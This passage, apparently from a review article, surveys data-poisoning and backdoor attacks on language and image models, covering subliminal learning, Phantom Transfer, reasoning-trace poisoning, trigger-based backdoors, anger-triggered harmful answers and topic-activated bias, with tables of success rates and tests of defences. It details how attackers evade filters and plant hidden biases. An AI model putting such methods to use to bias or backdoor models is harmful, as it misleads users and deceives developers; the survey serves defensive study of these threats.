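Model poisoning can have a similar effect. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports planting false biomedical facts in a model by changing 1.1 per cent of its parameters. The researchers tested 1,025 false facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

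### Text written for AI systems

In these experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the dataset, but an outside attacker has to publish it and hope that the developer collects it. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian news sites. The sites attract few human readers, and some researchers who track disinformation suspect that the operators write mainly for AI systems. Chatbots have repeated claims from these sites and linked to their articles.

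A link usually shows only that the chatbot found the article while answering. Many chatbots search the web and read some of the results before they reply, so they can repeat a false claim that was never in their training data. This is not data poisoning, and its effect ends when the search no longer returns the page. A bias learned in training, however, remains until the developer retrains or repairs the model. For systems that search documents or act as agents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection through retrieved text as often a more pressing risk than data poisoning.

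An investigator can start to separate the two explanations by switching off the chatbot's search function and asking again. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from retrieval. If it remains, the model may have learned it from the suspect site or from another source that made the same claim, or the answer may reflect a leading question. Comparing models whose training data end before and after the claim first appeared helps rule out some of these possibilities. If the training dataset is open, the investigator can also search it for the articles, but finding them would not prove that they changed the model's answers. To show that, someone would have to train one model with the articles and one without them, as Zhang and colleagues did with their invented conversations. Few people outside large companies can afford to do this at full scale.

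Such a network could plausibly produce enough text. Suppose it published 3 million articles of 500 tokens each. These would total 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.015 per cent of a 10-trillion-token dataset, which is between the shares used by Alber and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. But this assumes that the developer collects and keeps every article. Removing duplicates could greatly reduce the total if the sites copy one another, and the remaining articles would cover many subjects instead of repeating a few claims. The attacker would have the best chance with a subject that few other people write about, because little genuine text would compete with the false claims in training, and a chatbot that searched the web would find mostly the attacker's pages.

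## Bias passed on by data that never mentions its target

Training data can pass on a preference without naming the thing preferred, unlike the texts in the previous section, which openly state what the attacker wants the model to repeat. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on strings of numbers generated by another, and it picked up the other model's preference for a particular animal. They called this subliminal learning.

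### Numbers from a model that loves wolves

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models. The teacher and student started as identical copies. They told the teacher to love an animal, then asked it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550". A program discarded every reply containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without telling it about the animal, and asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favourite animal?", 100 times each.

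They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. A number called the rank limits how complex the addition can be. The table gives the share of answers that mention a wolf, for students based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained at rank 32. The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation, either names the assistant or is empty here.

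| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Qwen" (the default)** | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| **Empty** | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| **"ChatGPT"** | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The preference is strong only when the student is trained and tested with the same named system prompt. When the prompts differ, the rate depends almost entirely on the test prompt, so it probably reflects how often the model mentions wolves under that prompt anyway.

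The effect also depends on the LoRA rank. With the default prompt, the share was 1.0 per cent at rank 2 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. Their measure looks for an exact string of letters, so it misses "wolverine", an answer that students of wolf-loving teachers often gave. The original study found a more reliable effect in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not publish the service's training method, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies.

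The teacher and student usually have to be the same model, which is the more serious limit for an attacker. *Phantom Transfer* notes that the effect fell almost to zero when Qwen learned from data written by GPT-4o. An attacker would therefore have to know which model the victim plans to train and have access to it.

### How numbers can carry a preference

An early explanation was that certain words and numbers are entangled inside the model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Training on "087" would then make "owl" more likely. Later work found that the preference still passed to the student when the training data contained no entangled numbers. That work traced the effect to a few positions at which teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers, but this doesn't explain how the student turns that signal into a preference.

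In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns a steering vector from the teacher. A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. To find the teacher's vector, they recorded the teacher's activity with and without the instruction to love an animal and took the average difference. They found that fine-tuning had shifted the student's activity in a similar direction.

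To test whether the vector causes the effect, they removed it from a teacher that still had the instruction, and the teacher's numbers then passed on almost none of the preference. When they reset the student's activity along its own learned direction, more than half of the preference disappeared. The vector also helped to predict which preferences would transfer. Of 16 animals, students generally learned to favour the ones that steering could make a model favour. Neither steering nor training produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

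This account also explains why traits fail to pass between different models. Adding a vector for "loves owls" changes the model's output about owls, but also unrelated choices, such as which number comes next. Those side effects depend on how the model is built. A student model of the same kind can reproduce them by learning the vector, which also gives it the love of owls. In a different model, the same numbers do not correspond to that vector. Blank and colleagues found, for example, that steering OLMo toward a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen generated with that trait.

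They too found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. This limit may offer developers little protection, since Nief and colleagues point out that LoRA, a low-rank method, is common in commercial fine-tuning services.

Subliminal learning usually takes tens of thousands of examples. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small dataset contains too little information about the teacher's preference or too much noise. They gave the teacher a known steering vector and trained students to recover it. Some students were trained only on the tokens the teacher had picked, as in ordinary training data, and others on the probability the teacher had assigned to every possible token. The students trained on probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences, while those trained on picked tokens fell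 well short even with tens of thousands. The small dataset therefore contained enough information, but the random choice of each token obscured it.

Their analysis splits the vector into components. If λ is how strongly a component affects the teacher's numbers, then *k* training steps of size η recover a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)^*k*

of it. Components with a small λ take longest to learn. They also suffer most from noise, because the training that recovers a weak component magnifies the random error in it. By the same approximation, the error in a fully recovered component is typically about 1/√(*N*λ), where *N* is the number of training tokens. A component with a hundredth of the effect on the numbers therefore needs a hundred times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. Someone who publishes a poisoned dataset normally supplies only the chosen tokens, so the attacker has to supply a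 lot of them. However, they can reuse their prompts, since new replies to old prompts worked as well as replies to new ones.

### Short answers to ordinary prompts

The attack in *Phantom Transfer* also uses a teacher model that is told to love a target, such as the United Kingdom. Instead of number sequences, it uses Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions, and the researchers tell the teacher to answer in as few words as possible. When asked what an API is, a teacher that loved the UK replied, "A software intermediary."

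The researchers then remove anything that refers to the target. About 100 search patterns per target catch direct and indirect references, such as "Parliament" and "sterling" for the UK. GPT-5.1-mini, given a description of the attack, also scores every remaining answer three times, and they discard the answer if any score is above zero. The remaining data looks like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. Except where stated otherwise, every example in it comes from the biased teacher, so the dataset is 100 per cent poisoned.

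To measure success, the researchers asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite president" and counted how often it named the target. The table shows results for students trained on data from Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. The last three students had smaller datasets of 20,000 examples and only two of the four targets.

| Student | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | UK |
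|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 80% | 84% | 16% | 44% |
| **GPT-4.1 Mini** | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 62% | 92% | 18% | 34% |
| **OLMo-2-13B** | 42% | 74% | 2% | 10% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 40% | 74% | – | – |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 12% | 96% | – | – |
| **Gemma-4-12B** | 38% | 6% | – | – |

When the teacher was not instructed to love the target, students trained on its data named the target at most 2 per cent of the time in the first four rows and never in the last three. The attack therefore works between unrelated models, where subliminal learning mostly fails. It even worked on Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning.

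The success rates vary a lot, and each comes from one training run and 50 questions. A second score also accepted related answers, such as "Christianity" for Catholicism or "Bush" for Reagan. If both scores came from the same answers, the second could not be lower than the first, but for GPT-4.1 Mini and Reagan the first was 76 per cent and the second was 70. The two scores must therefore come from separate answers, and differences of several points between runs mean little.

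With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the attack worked best on GPT-4.1 itself, where its average success rate was 93 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in OLMo-2, 41 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 18 per cent in Gemma-3. The attack may therefore still work better when the teacher and the trained model are the same, though there was no such advantage with Gemma-3 as the teacher. The averages for GPT-4.1 as the teacher exclude Stalin, for whom it could not produce an effective dataset, possibly because its safety training kept it from playing the role.

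### The share of poison and the kind of prompt

The researchers varied the amount of poison in experiments with Catholicism as the target and Gemma-3 as the student. They found that the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. For backdoors, by contrast, other researchers found that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough.

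They also sorted the prompts by how many different answers each allows. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open prompts, such as requests for a metaphor, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20 per cent of the time for the same number of answers to moderately open prompts. An open prompt leaves the teacher more choices that can reflect its preference. Poisoned answers to narrow questions, such as who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, still had some effect, since adding them to the open-prompt answers produced a stronger bias than adding clean answers did.

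The attack's success also depends on the target. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 Mini wrote 10,000 answers for each of 30 public figures. The largest student, Gemma-3-27B, named only 11 of the figures more often by at least ten percentage points, compared with 6 for each of the two smaller versions. The largest rises were mostly for people the model already favoured, such as Nelson Mandela and Marie Curie. The rate did not rise for Pablo Picasso or Al Capone. These questions were broader ("Who is your favourite person?"), so each figure competed with more names than Reagan does among presidents, but the results still suggest that an attacker can't reliably promote just any target.

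### Eleven defences against the data

*Phantom Transfer* tests 11 ways of cleaning the dataset before training, including a baseline that deletes 10 per cent of examples at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the cleaned data. The "informed" versions assume a defender who knows the target and exactly how the attack works.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
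|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| **Random deletion** | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| **Word frequency** | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| **Word frequency, informed** | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| **Language-model judge** | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| **Language-model judge, informed** | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| **Paraphrasing every answer** | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| **SPECTRE** | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
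| **Activation clustering** | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| **Isolation forest** | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| **Spectral signatures** | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| **Classifier trained on the poison** | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The word-frequency filter deletes examples containing words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset. Its informed version uses the ideal reference, a clean dataset from the same teacher. The basic judge, GPT-5.1-mini, looks for suspicious themes in up to 1,000 examples and deletes the examples that match them. The informed judge is given a description of the attack instead. None of the four filters flagged more than 5.8 per cent of the examples in any poisoned dataset. The basic filters flagged similar shares of a clean dataset, 3.6 per cent for word frequency and 7.8 per cent for the judge.

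The filters do work on other attacks. Both basic versions caught every example of a backdoor that uses the odd word "BadMagick". An informed GPT-5 judge also caught every example of two attacks that hide the answers to multiple-choice questions in innocent wording, such as the name of a flower.

However, two features of the experiment favour the attacker. The attacker has already filtered the data using GPT-5.1-mini and a description of the attack, almost exactly as the informed judge does, so most of what the judge could catch is gone before the defender starts. The dataset is also 100 per cent poisoned, and deleting examples doesn't change that percentage. If the attack's success depends on the percentage, a filter could hardly work here unless it happened to remove the most potent examples. According to the paper, mixing in clean data can weaken the attack, but the defender needs enough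 data they can trust.

Paraphrasing changes every example, so it avoids this problem, and it was the most effective of the six main defences. Across four students and four targets, the average success rate was 51 per cent with no defence, 56 per cent after random deletion and 36 per cent after paraphrasing. In GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the rate by at least half for three of the four targets, although the paper calls the reductions marginal. Paraphrasing still left the bias far above the clean level of under 1 per cent.

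The last defence in the table is a classifier, and it is unrealistically strong because the researchers trained it on real poison for the same four targets. It sorts examples into five classes, clean data and the four targets, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The paper gives its accuracy as about 30 per cent in one place and 40 per cent in another. The poisoned answers therefore differ detectably from clean ones, but often too slightly to identify a single example. The classifier was best at recognising the Stalin data, and the Stalin attack was the only one it stopped completely.

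### Questioning the finished model

The researchers also tried to detect the bias after training, in models poisoned to favour Reagan. Petri, a framework in which one language model questions another and a third judges the conversation, was of little use. With its standard instructions, it gave the poisoned models scores of 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, compared with 6.4 for a clean model.

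Four direct questions, such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", worked better. A GPT-5 judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models, but also in 30 per cent of the evaluations of the clean model. It was much less successful at identifying the problem, mentioning Reagan in 40 per cent of cases for GPT-4.1, 30 per cent for Gemma-3, and never for the other two. None of the four questions concerned presidents. An auditor who happened to ask a poisoned model for its favourite president would have got "Reagan" most of the time.

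The researchers then built a version with a trigger. They had one teacher rewrite the prompts as if it loved Reagan and answer them as if it loved Catholicism, filtered out references to both, and mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. The students named Catholicism more often when a question about religion mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. The informed judge and paraphrasing also failed to stop this version.

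Audits were worse at detecting this kind of bias. Direct questioning raised suspicion in 20 per cent of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 10 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10 per cent for a clean model. Gemma-3 was an exception at 80 per cent. The judge's explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism for any of the four models.

An ordinary benchmark might have made the version without a trigger easier to detect. The paper lists scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but doesn't discuss the differences between them. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56 per cent after training on clean answers from Gemma-3, but between 23 and 36 per cent after training on poisoned ones. Gemma-3 itself scored 43 per cent after training on the clean answers and between 9 and 27 per cent after training on the poisoned ones. When GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, the differences were smaller,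 and GPT-4.1's own score hardly changed. But a developer with no clean version for comparison might blame a low score on the training in brevity.

### Why the bias crosses between models

The steering-vector account can't easily explain these results, because it predicts that transfer between different models should fail. The researchers tested it by steering Gemma-3-4B toward each target and training students on its unfiltered output. Much of this output expressed the bias openly. For example, the model steered toward Catholicism mentioned the beauty of God's creation when asked why someone might visit a zoo. Yet the students named the target or something related less than 20 per cent of the time in most settings, and 26 per cent at most. The paper calls this result confusing and doesn't rule out other ways of building the vector.

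*Phantom Transfer* suggests instead that different models learn similar associations from similar text. If British writers tend to use certain words and phrasings, models from different companies will associate that style with Britain, and a student model that learns the style may come to favor Britain in general. This would explain why the effect survives paraphrasing and why open-ended prompts pass on more of it.

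Some of the examples that got past the attacker's filters fit this explanation. The pro-UK teacher gave "Tea. Rain." as two examples of a liquid and spelled "optimisation" with an *s*. The pro-Stalin teacher made up the password "Vostok77". The informed judge caught these, but the other examples may contain fainter associations. If so, the data never mention the target but, unlike number strings, still carry meaning related to it, and Phantom Transfer may work quite differently from subliminal learning. Nobody has yet identified the features that carry the bias.

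It is also unclear how widely the fragility of subliminal learning applies. The researchers trained their open students with LoRA at rank 8 and the GPT models through OpenAI's service, and they report no run that trained all of a model's weights. They also did not test whether people reading the dataset would notice a pattern.

### Bias hidden in reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them on public datasets in which each example has a question, a reasoning trace and a final answer. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the traces. They left the questions unchanged and the final answers correct, so checking the answers doesn't reveal the poisoning.

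The attacker chooses a target subject that the training questions don't cover and works the unwanted behaviour into reasoning about something else. In one example, the attacker alters the reasoning traces for organic chemistry questions, and the trained model gives biased recommendations when a user asks about online privacy. To score such an attack, a program can prompt the model with a question about securing a home wifi network and check whether the answer recommends NordVPN. The attack is topic-activated because the user has to raise the target subject but doesn't have to type a trigger.

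Unlike in Phantom Transfer, the attacker weaves adversarial reasoning into the traces, so a close reader could in principle find it. But a single trace often runs to thousands of tokens, and OpenThoughts-114k, a dataset that users download about 76,000 times a month, has 228,000 examples.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using advertisements, false concepts and insecure code as the planted behaviours. They report success rates above 70 per cent on the target subjects. An earlier attack on reasoning models that used subjects as triggers and kept the answers clean had a success rate of only 5 to 15 per cent.

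The poisoned datasets also improved the models' scores by 10 to 15 per cent on three tests of science and mathematics. The improvement probably comes from the reasoning examples, which a clean copy would also contain. But a developer who sees the higher scores has a reason to keep using the poisoned copy.

Neither of the main defences tested was reliable. One flags text that a language model assigns low probability, but it was ineffective because the altered traces read naturally. The other uses a language model to check each trace for consistency. It detected a meaningful share of the poison, but only at settings that also removed many clean examples, which would make the dataset less useful for training.

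## Access, amount of poison, and attacks that activate on a topic

The attacks described so far need very different amounts of poison. Zhang and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor by poisoning 0.001 per cent of the training data, while Phantom Transfer worked best when every example was poisoned. Much of this difference depends on how many clean examples counteract the poison on the prompts the attacker targets. The attacks also differ in what the attacker needs access to.

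### What each attacker must control

| | Label flipping | Backdoor | Trigger-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage of access** | Captions, fine-tuning answers or preference choices | Data at any stage; in some attacks the training code or the finished model | Data at any stage |
| **Knowledge needed** | None for random flips; the data's features for chosen flips | A trigger that is rare in ordinary data | Little for planted claims; the dataset's proportions for associative poisoning |
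| **Control of training** | No | Not necessarily | No |
| **Role at inference** | None | Someone must put the trigger in the input | None |
| **Who is affected** | Users whose prompts resemble the mislabelled examples | Users whose input contains the trigger | Every user, or everyone who raises the subject |
| **Who gains** | Someone who wants the model to fail, or to favour one kind of answer | Someone who knows the trigger and can place it | Someone who profits from a lasting shift, such as an advertiser |

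Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in language models just by inserting documents into the training data. Mohus and colleagues cite this result, but in the same section they write that all existing backdoor attacks on generative models assume access to the training process, because the attacker has to alter the loss function or pair inputs with outputs. They would therefore fill in one cell of the table differently, but their claim is too strong.

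The claim is closer to the truth for image generators. In *Trigger without Trace* (2025), for example, the attacker has the model's parameters, retrains its text encoder to respond to a certain sentence structure, and uploads the altered model for others to use. But *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who adds captioned pictures to the training data and needs no access to the training pipeline. Anyone who publishes a captioned picture online has already paired an input with an output.

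In one respect, associative poisoning requires more access than a backdoor planted through documents, because the attacker has to replace existing samples. Souly and colleagues' attacker only has to add text.

### The local poison share

We can calculate roughly how much an attacker gains by concentrating the poison on certain prompts. Suppose a fraction *e* of the training examples is poison. Let *p*(*x*) be how often the prompt *x* occurs among the clean examples, and *q*(*x*) how often it occurs among the poisoned ones. The local poison share is the poisoned fraction of the examples with that prompt:

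*w*(*x*) = *e* *q*(*x*) / (*e* *q*(*x*) + (1 − *e*) *p*(*x*))

Now take any property of the output, such as recommending a certain printer. Suppose it occurs at a rate *a* in the clean examples with this prompt and at a rate *b* in the poisoned ones. A model that exactly matches its training data will produce it at the rate

(1 − *w*)*a* + *wb*

The poison therefore changes the rate by *w*(*b* − *a*). Since *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, the change cannot exceed *w*. In the earlier example of 700 planted printer comparisons and 300 genuine ones, *w* is 0.7, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, so the rate rises by 35 percentage points, from 50 to 85 per cent.

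The table shows the formula's results for 250 poisoned examples. The last column shows the results if the developer collects ten times as much clean data of the same kind.

| Where the attacker puts the 250 examples | Local share with 1,000,000 clean examples | Local share with 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **On a trigger that no clean example contains** | 100% | 100% |
| **On a topic with 2,500 clean examples per million** | 9% | 1% |
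| **Evenly across all prompts** | 0.025% | 0.0025% |

The attacker would need 100,000 examples in the smaller dataset to reach a local share of 9 per cent on every prompt, 400 times as many as for the topic alone. This fits the silent branding results. When 5 per cent of the pictures were poisoned and tied to a trigger phrase, prompts containing the phrase produced the logo about as often as when all the pictures were poisoned without a trigger.

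The same limit applies when the attacker swaps examples and keeps the number for each prompt fixed. In the hospital collection, the attacker replaced 180 of the women among the 400 doctors with men, so the local share for "a doctor" was 45 per cent. The proportion of men rose by the same amount, from 50 to 95 per cent. Associative poisoning needs a lot of poison because it targets features that are common in the clean data.

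This idealised argument assumes that the model matches its data exactly, gives every example equal weight and learns about each prompt separately. It also concerns how often a model gives an answer when it samples from its distribution. If a model instead always gives its most probable answer and two brands are almost tied, a tiny change in probability can switch every recommendation.

Real prompts seldom repeat word for word, so applying the formula means counting examples on the same subject, and it is often unclear which ones to include. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million captioned pictures. The word "portrait" appears in 0.17 per cent of the captions, and either it or a related word appears in 3.28 per cent. An attacker's local share on portraits could therefore differ by a factor of about 19,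 depending on which captions the model treats as relevant.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly and colleagues tested whether larger datasets dilute a backdoor. The group included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and dataset size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

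Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, as in the denial-of-service attack by Zhang and colleagues. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity, or unpredictability, of text generated with and without the trigger. They judged that a rise of 50 marked a noticeable failure of the model.

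The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor still worked.

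The researchers then tried a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original training. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well at every share of poison they tried, from 0.1 to 5 per cent. But the model needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

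Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Varying the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

The local poison share explains why the percentage matters so little here. If no clean document contains the trigger, *w* is 100 per cent whatever the dataset's size. But the formula can't explain why 250 documents succeed where 100 fail, since even one poisoned document would give a local share of 100 per cent. The required number depends on how a model learns and may differ for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

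The formula also fails to predict that a backdoor weakens with further training. When the researchers trained Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the language switch gradually became less reliable, even though none of that text showed the model a different response to the trigger. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that some do, such as those that make the model produce gibberish, but that jailbreaking backdoors may not.

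Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as datasets grow, because there are more places to insert the same few documents. This holds for a rare trigger, but not for poison spread evenly across prompts, where the number of examples has to grow with the dataset. A topic-activated attack lies between these cases, because a larger scrape usually contains more genuine text about the topic, but still very little if the topic is obscure. Similarly, in the study by Zhang and colleagues, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data could shift a model's beliefs because the poison made up a much larger share of the text comparing any two particular products.

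The formula is undefined for a prompt that appears in neither the clean data nor the poison, because *w* is then zero divided by zero. Models still answer such prompts by generalising from similar ones. In Phantom Transfer, the student model learned to name Catholicism although its training data contained no mention of religion. The attack's success depended on the percentage of poison, as expected for an effect spread across all prompts, but the formula can't predict how strong the bias would be on a question about religion.

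### Combinations that ordinary users produce

Some attackers choose conditions that ordinary users' prompts will meet but that are rare in clean data. Naseh and colleagues used pairs of common words, such as "president" and "writing". When both words appear in a prompt, the poisoned model draws a bald president with a red tie. Many clean captions contain one of the words, but far fewer contain both, so poisoned examples can make up a large share of the captions that contain both.

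GPT-4 wrote prompts containing both trigger words and the unwanted feature, and Midjourney generated matching pictures. The unwanted feature was removed from the captions, and pairs whose picture and caption matched poorly were discarded. Clean pictures for each word alone were included to teach the model to add the feature only when both words appear. An attack used 400 poisoned pictures and cost between $12 and $18.

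The planted feature appeared in 74 to 100 per cent of 1,000 pictures when each attack was tested with one fixed prompt, such as "a photo of a president writing a letter". The table gives Stable Diffusion XL results for more varied prompts, with the clean model's figure before each arrow and the poisoned model's figure after it.

| Words | Planted feature | Prompts with both words | Prompts with one word |
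|---|---|---|---|
| **President, writing** | Bald, red tie | 12.0% → 64.6% | 4.4% → 9.8% |
| **Chinese, eating** | Old person | 43.9% → 68.8% | 27.6% → 36.2% |
| **Professor, cinematic** | Woman | 8.6% → 68.5% | 15.3% → 48.8% |

Naseh and colleagues report that the attack made the planted features four to eight times as common. For the Chinese diner, the factor was only 1.6, because the clean model already drew an old person often. The professor attack was meant to activate when a prompt contained both of its words, but the share of women more than tripled with only one. A tester who didn't know the combination could have found this bias by asking for professors.

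These results don't show how well the attack would work if the fine-tuning set also included many clean pictures whose captions contain both words. As the paper describes it, the set contained only the poisoned pictures and clean pictures for each separate word, so it had almost no clean examples of the combination to counteract the poison.

An attack can also activate on the user's tone. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) poisoned preference data so that a model would give harmful answers to violent requests from angry users. The attacker, an annotator, adds an angry sentence to a violent request and marks the harmful answer as the better one, which combines a backdoor with label flipping.

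If every poisoned request contained the same angry sentence, the model might learn only that sentence. Dutta and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1 to write more than 5,000 different expressions of anger. They converted these into lists of numbers representing their meaning and style, grouped similar ones, and used the most typical sentence from each group. They tested the model with angry sentences it had not seen in training.

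The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer. "SUDO" is an existing attack whose only trigger is that word. The attack with random sentences uses the same number of angry sentences as GREAT, but without the grouping.

| | 1% poison: trigger seen in training | 1% poison: new angry sentence | 10% poison: trigger seen in training | 10% poison: new angry sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
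| **SUDO** | 71.0% | 47.8% | 87.4% | 51.2% |
| **Random angry sentences** | 66.6% | 62.4% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| **GREAT** | 69.3% | 71.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

GREAT worked as well on new sentences as on those in the training data, even on subjects that the training data did not cover. The model had learned to respond to anger in general. The local poison share cannot predict this generalisation, because the new sentences had no examples of their own.

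Not all of the harmful answers are due to anger, however. The GREAT models also answered harmfully on 24 to 28 per cent of normal inputs, and a model trained to respond only to the word "SUDO" still gave harmful answers to about half of the angry requests. The difference between GREAT and SUDO on new sentences is therefore a better measure of what the angry examples added. It was 24 percentage points at 1 per cent poison and 34 at 10 per cent.

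Dutta and colleagues tested six existing defences on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, with 10 per cent poison. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 75.8 per cent of new angry sentences. Five defences left the rate above 70 per cent, and the sixth, which merges the model's weights with those of other models, reduced it to 53.2 per cent. A GPT-5.2 auditor became better at finding the poisoned examples as the researchers told it more about the attack, but a real defender would rarely know that the attacker had chosen anger.

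### A single subject or word

An attack on a single subject reaches more users, but the attacker has to compete with any clean data that mention the subject. Jun Yan and colleagues introduced one such attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023). It uses nearly the same method as AutoPoison, the McDonald's advertising attack, but only on prompts about the chosen subject. For questions about Joe Biden, for example, the attacker has one model write the training answers with the added instruction "Describe Joe Biden negatively". A model trained on those answers then behaves as if every question about Biden included the instruction, while it answers other questions normally.

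In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared this attack with four others on Llama-2-7b-chat. They assumed that the attacker builds and distributes the model, and so can poison as much of the fine-tuning data as they like. The topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. GPT-5-nano rated how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1. These scores measure the strength of the bias, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 40 per cent of the answers were negative.

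The table shows the average score over the three subjects when the attacker wanted negative answers. The original model scored 0.13.

| Attack | Condition | 5% poison | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Virtual Prompt Injection** | Subject | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| **Fine-tuning on the model's own negative answers** | Subject | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| **DPO with the negative answer preferred** | Subject | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
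| **Composite Backdoor Attack** | Several trigger words together | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| **EmbedX** | Trigger words | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Virtual Prompt Injection worked as well with 5 per cent poison as with 100 per cent. This is expected if an attack's success depends on the local poison share. The clean fine-tuning examples were not about the chosen subject, so the share on that subject was always 100 per cent. The same was true of the attack that fine-tuned the model on its own negative answers, but that attack had almost no effect until all the data were poisoned. Das and colleagues suggest that Virtual Prompt Injection did better because GPT-4, a more capable model, wrote its training answers.

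This difference also weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that attacks activated by a subject generally produce negative bias better than those activated by particular words. Much of the advantage comes from Virtual Prompt Injection. When the model learned from its own answers instead, fine-tuning on a subject scored 0.21 on average, the same as the Composite Backdoor Attack. Using DPO against Biden with 5 per cent poison produced one of the study's highest scores, 0.61, but badly damaged the model. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

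None of the attacks made the answers much more positive. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, barely below the original 0.13. The original model's answers about all three subjects were already favourable, so they had little room to become more positive. In the formula, *b* was already close to *a*, so even a local share of 100 per cent changes little. Das and colleagues also found that the original model gave their positive training answers a lower probability than the negative ones, which may have made the positive answers harder to learn.

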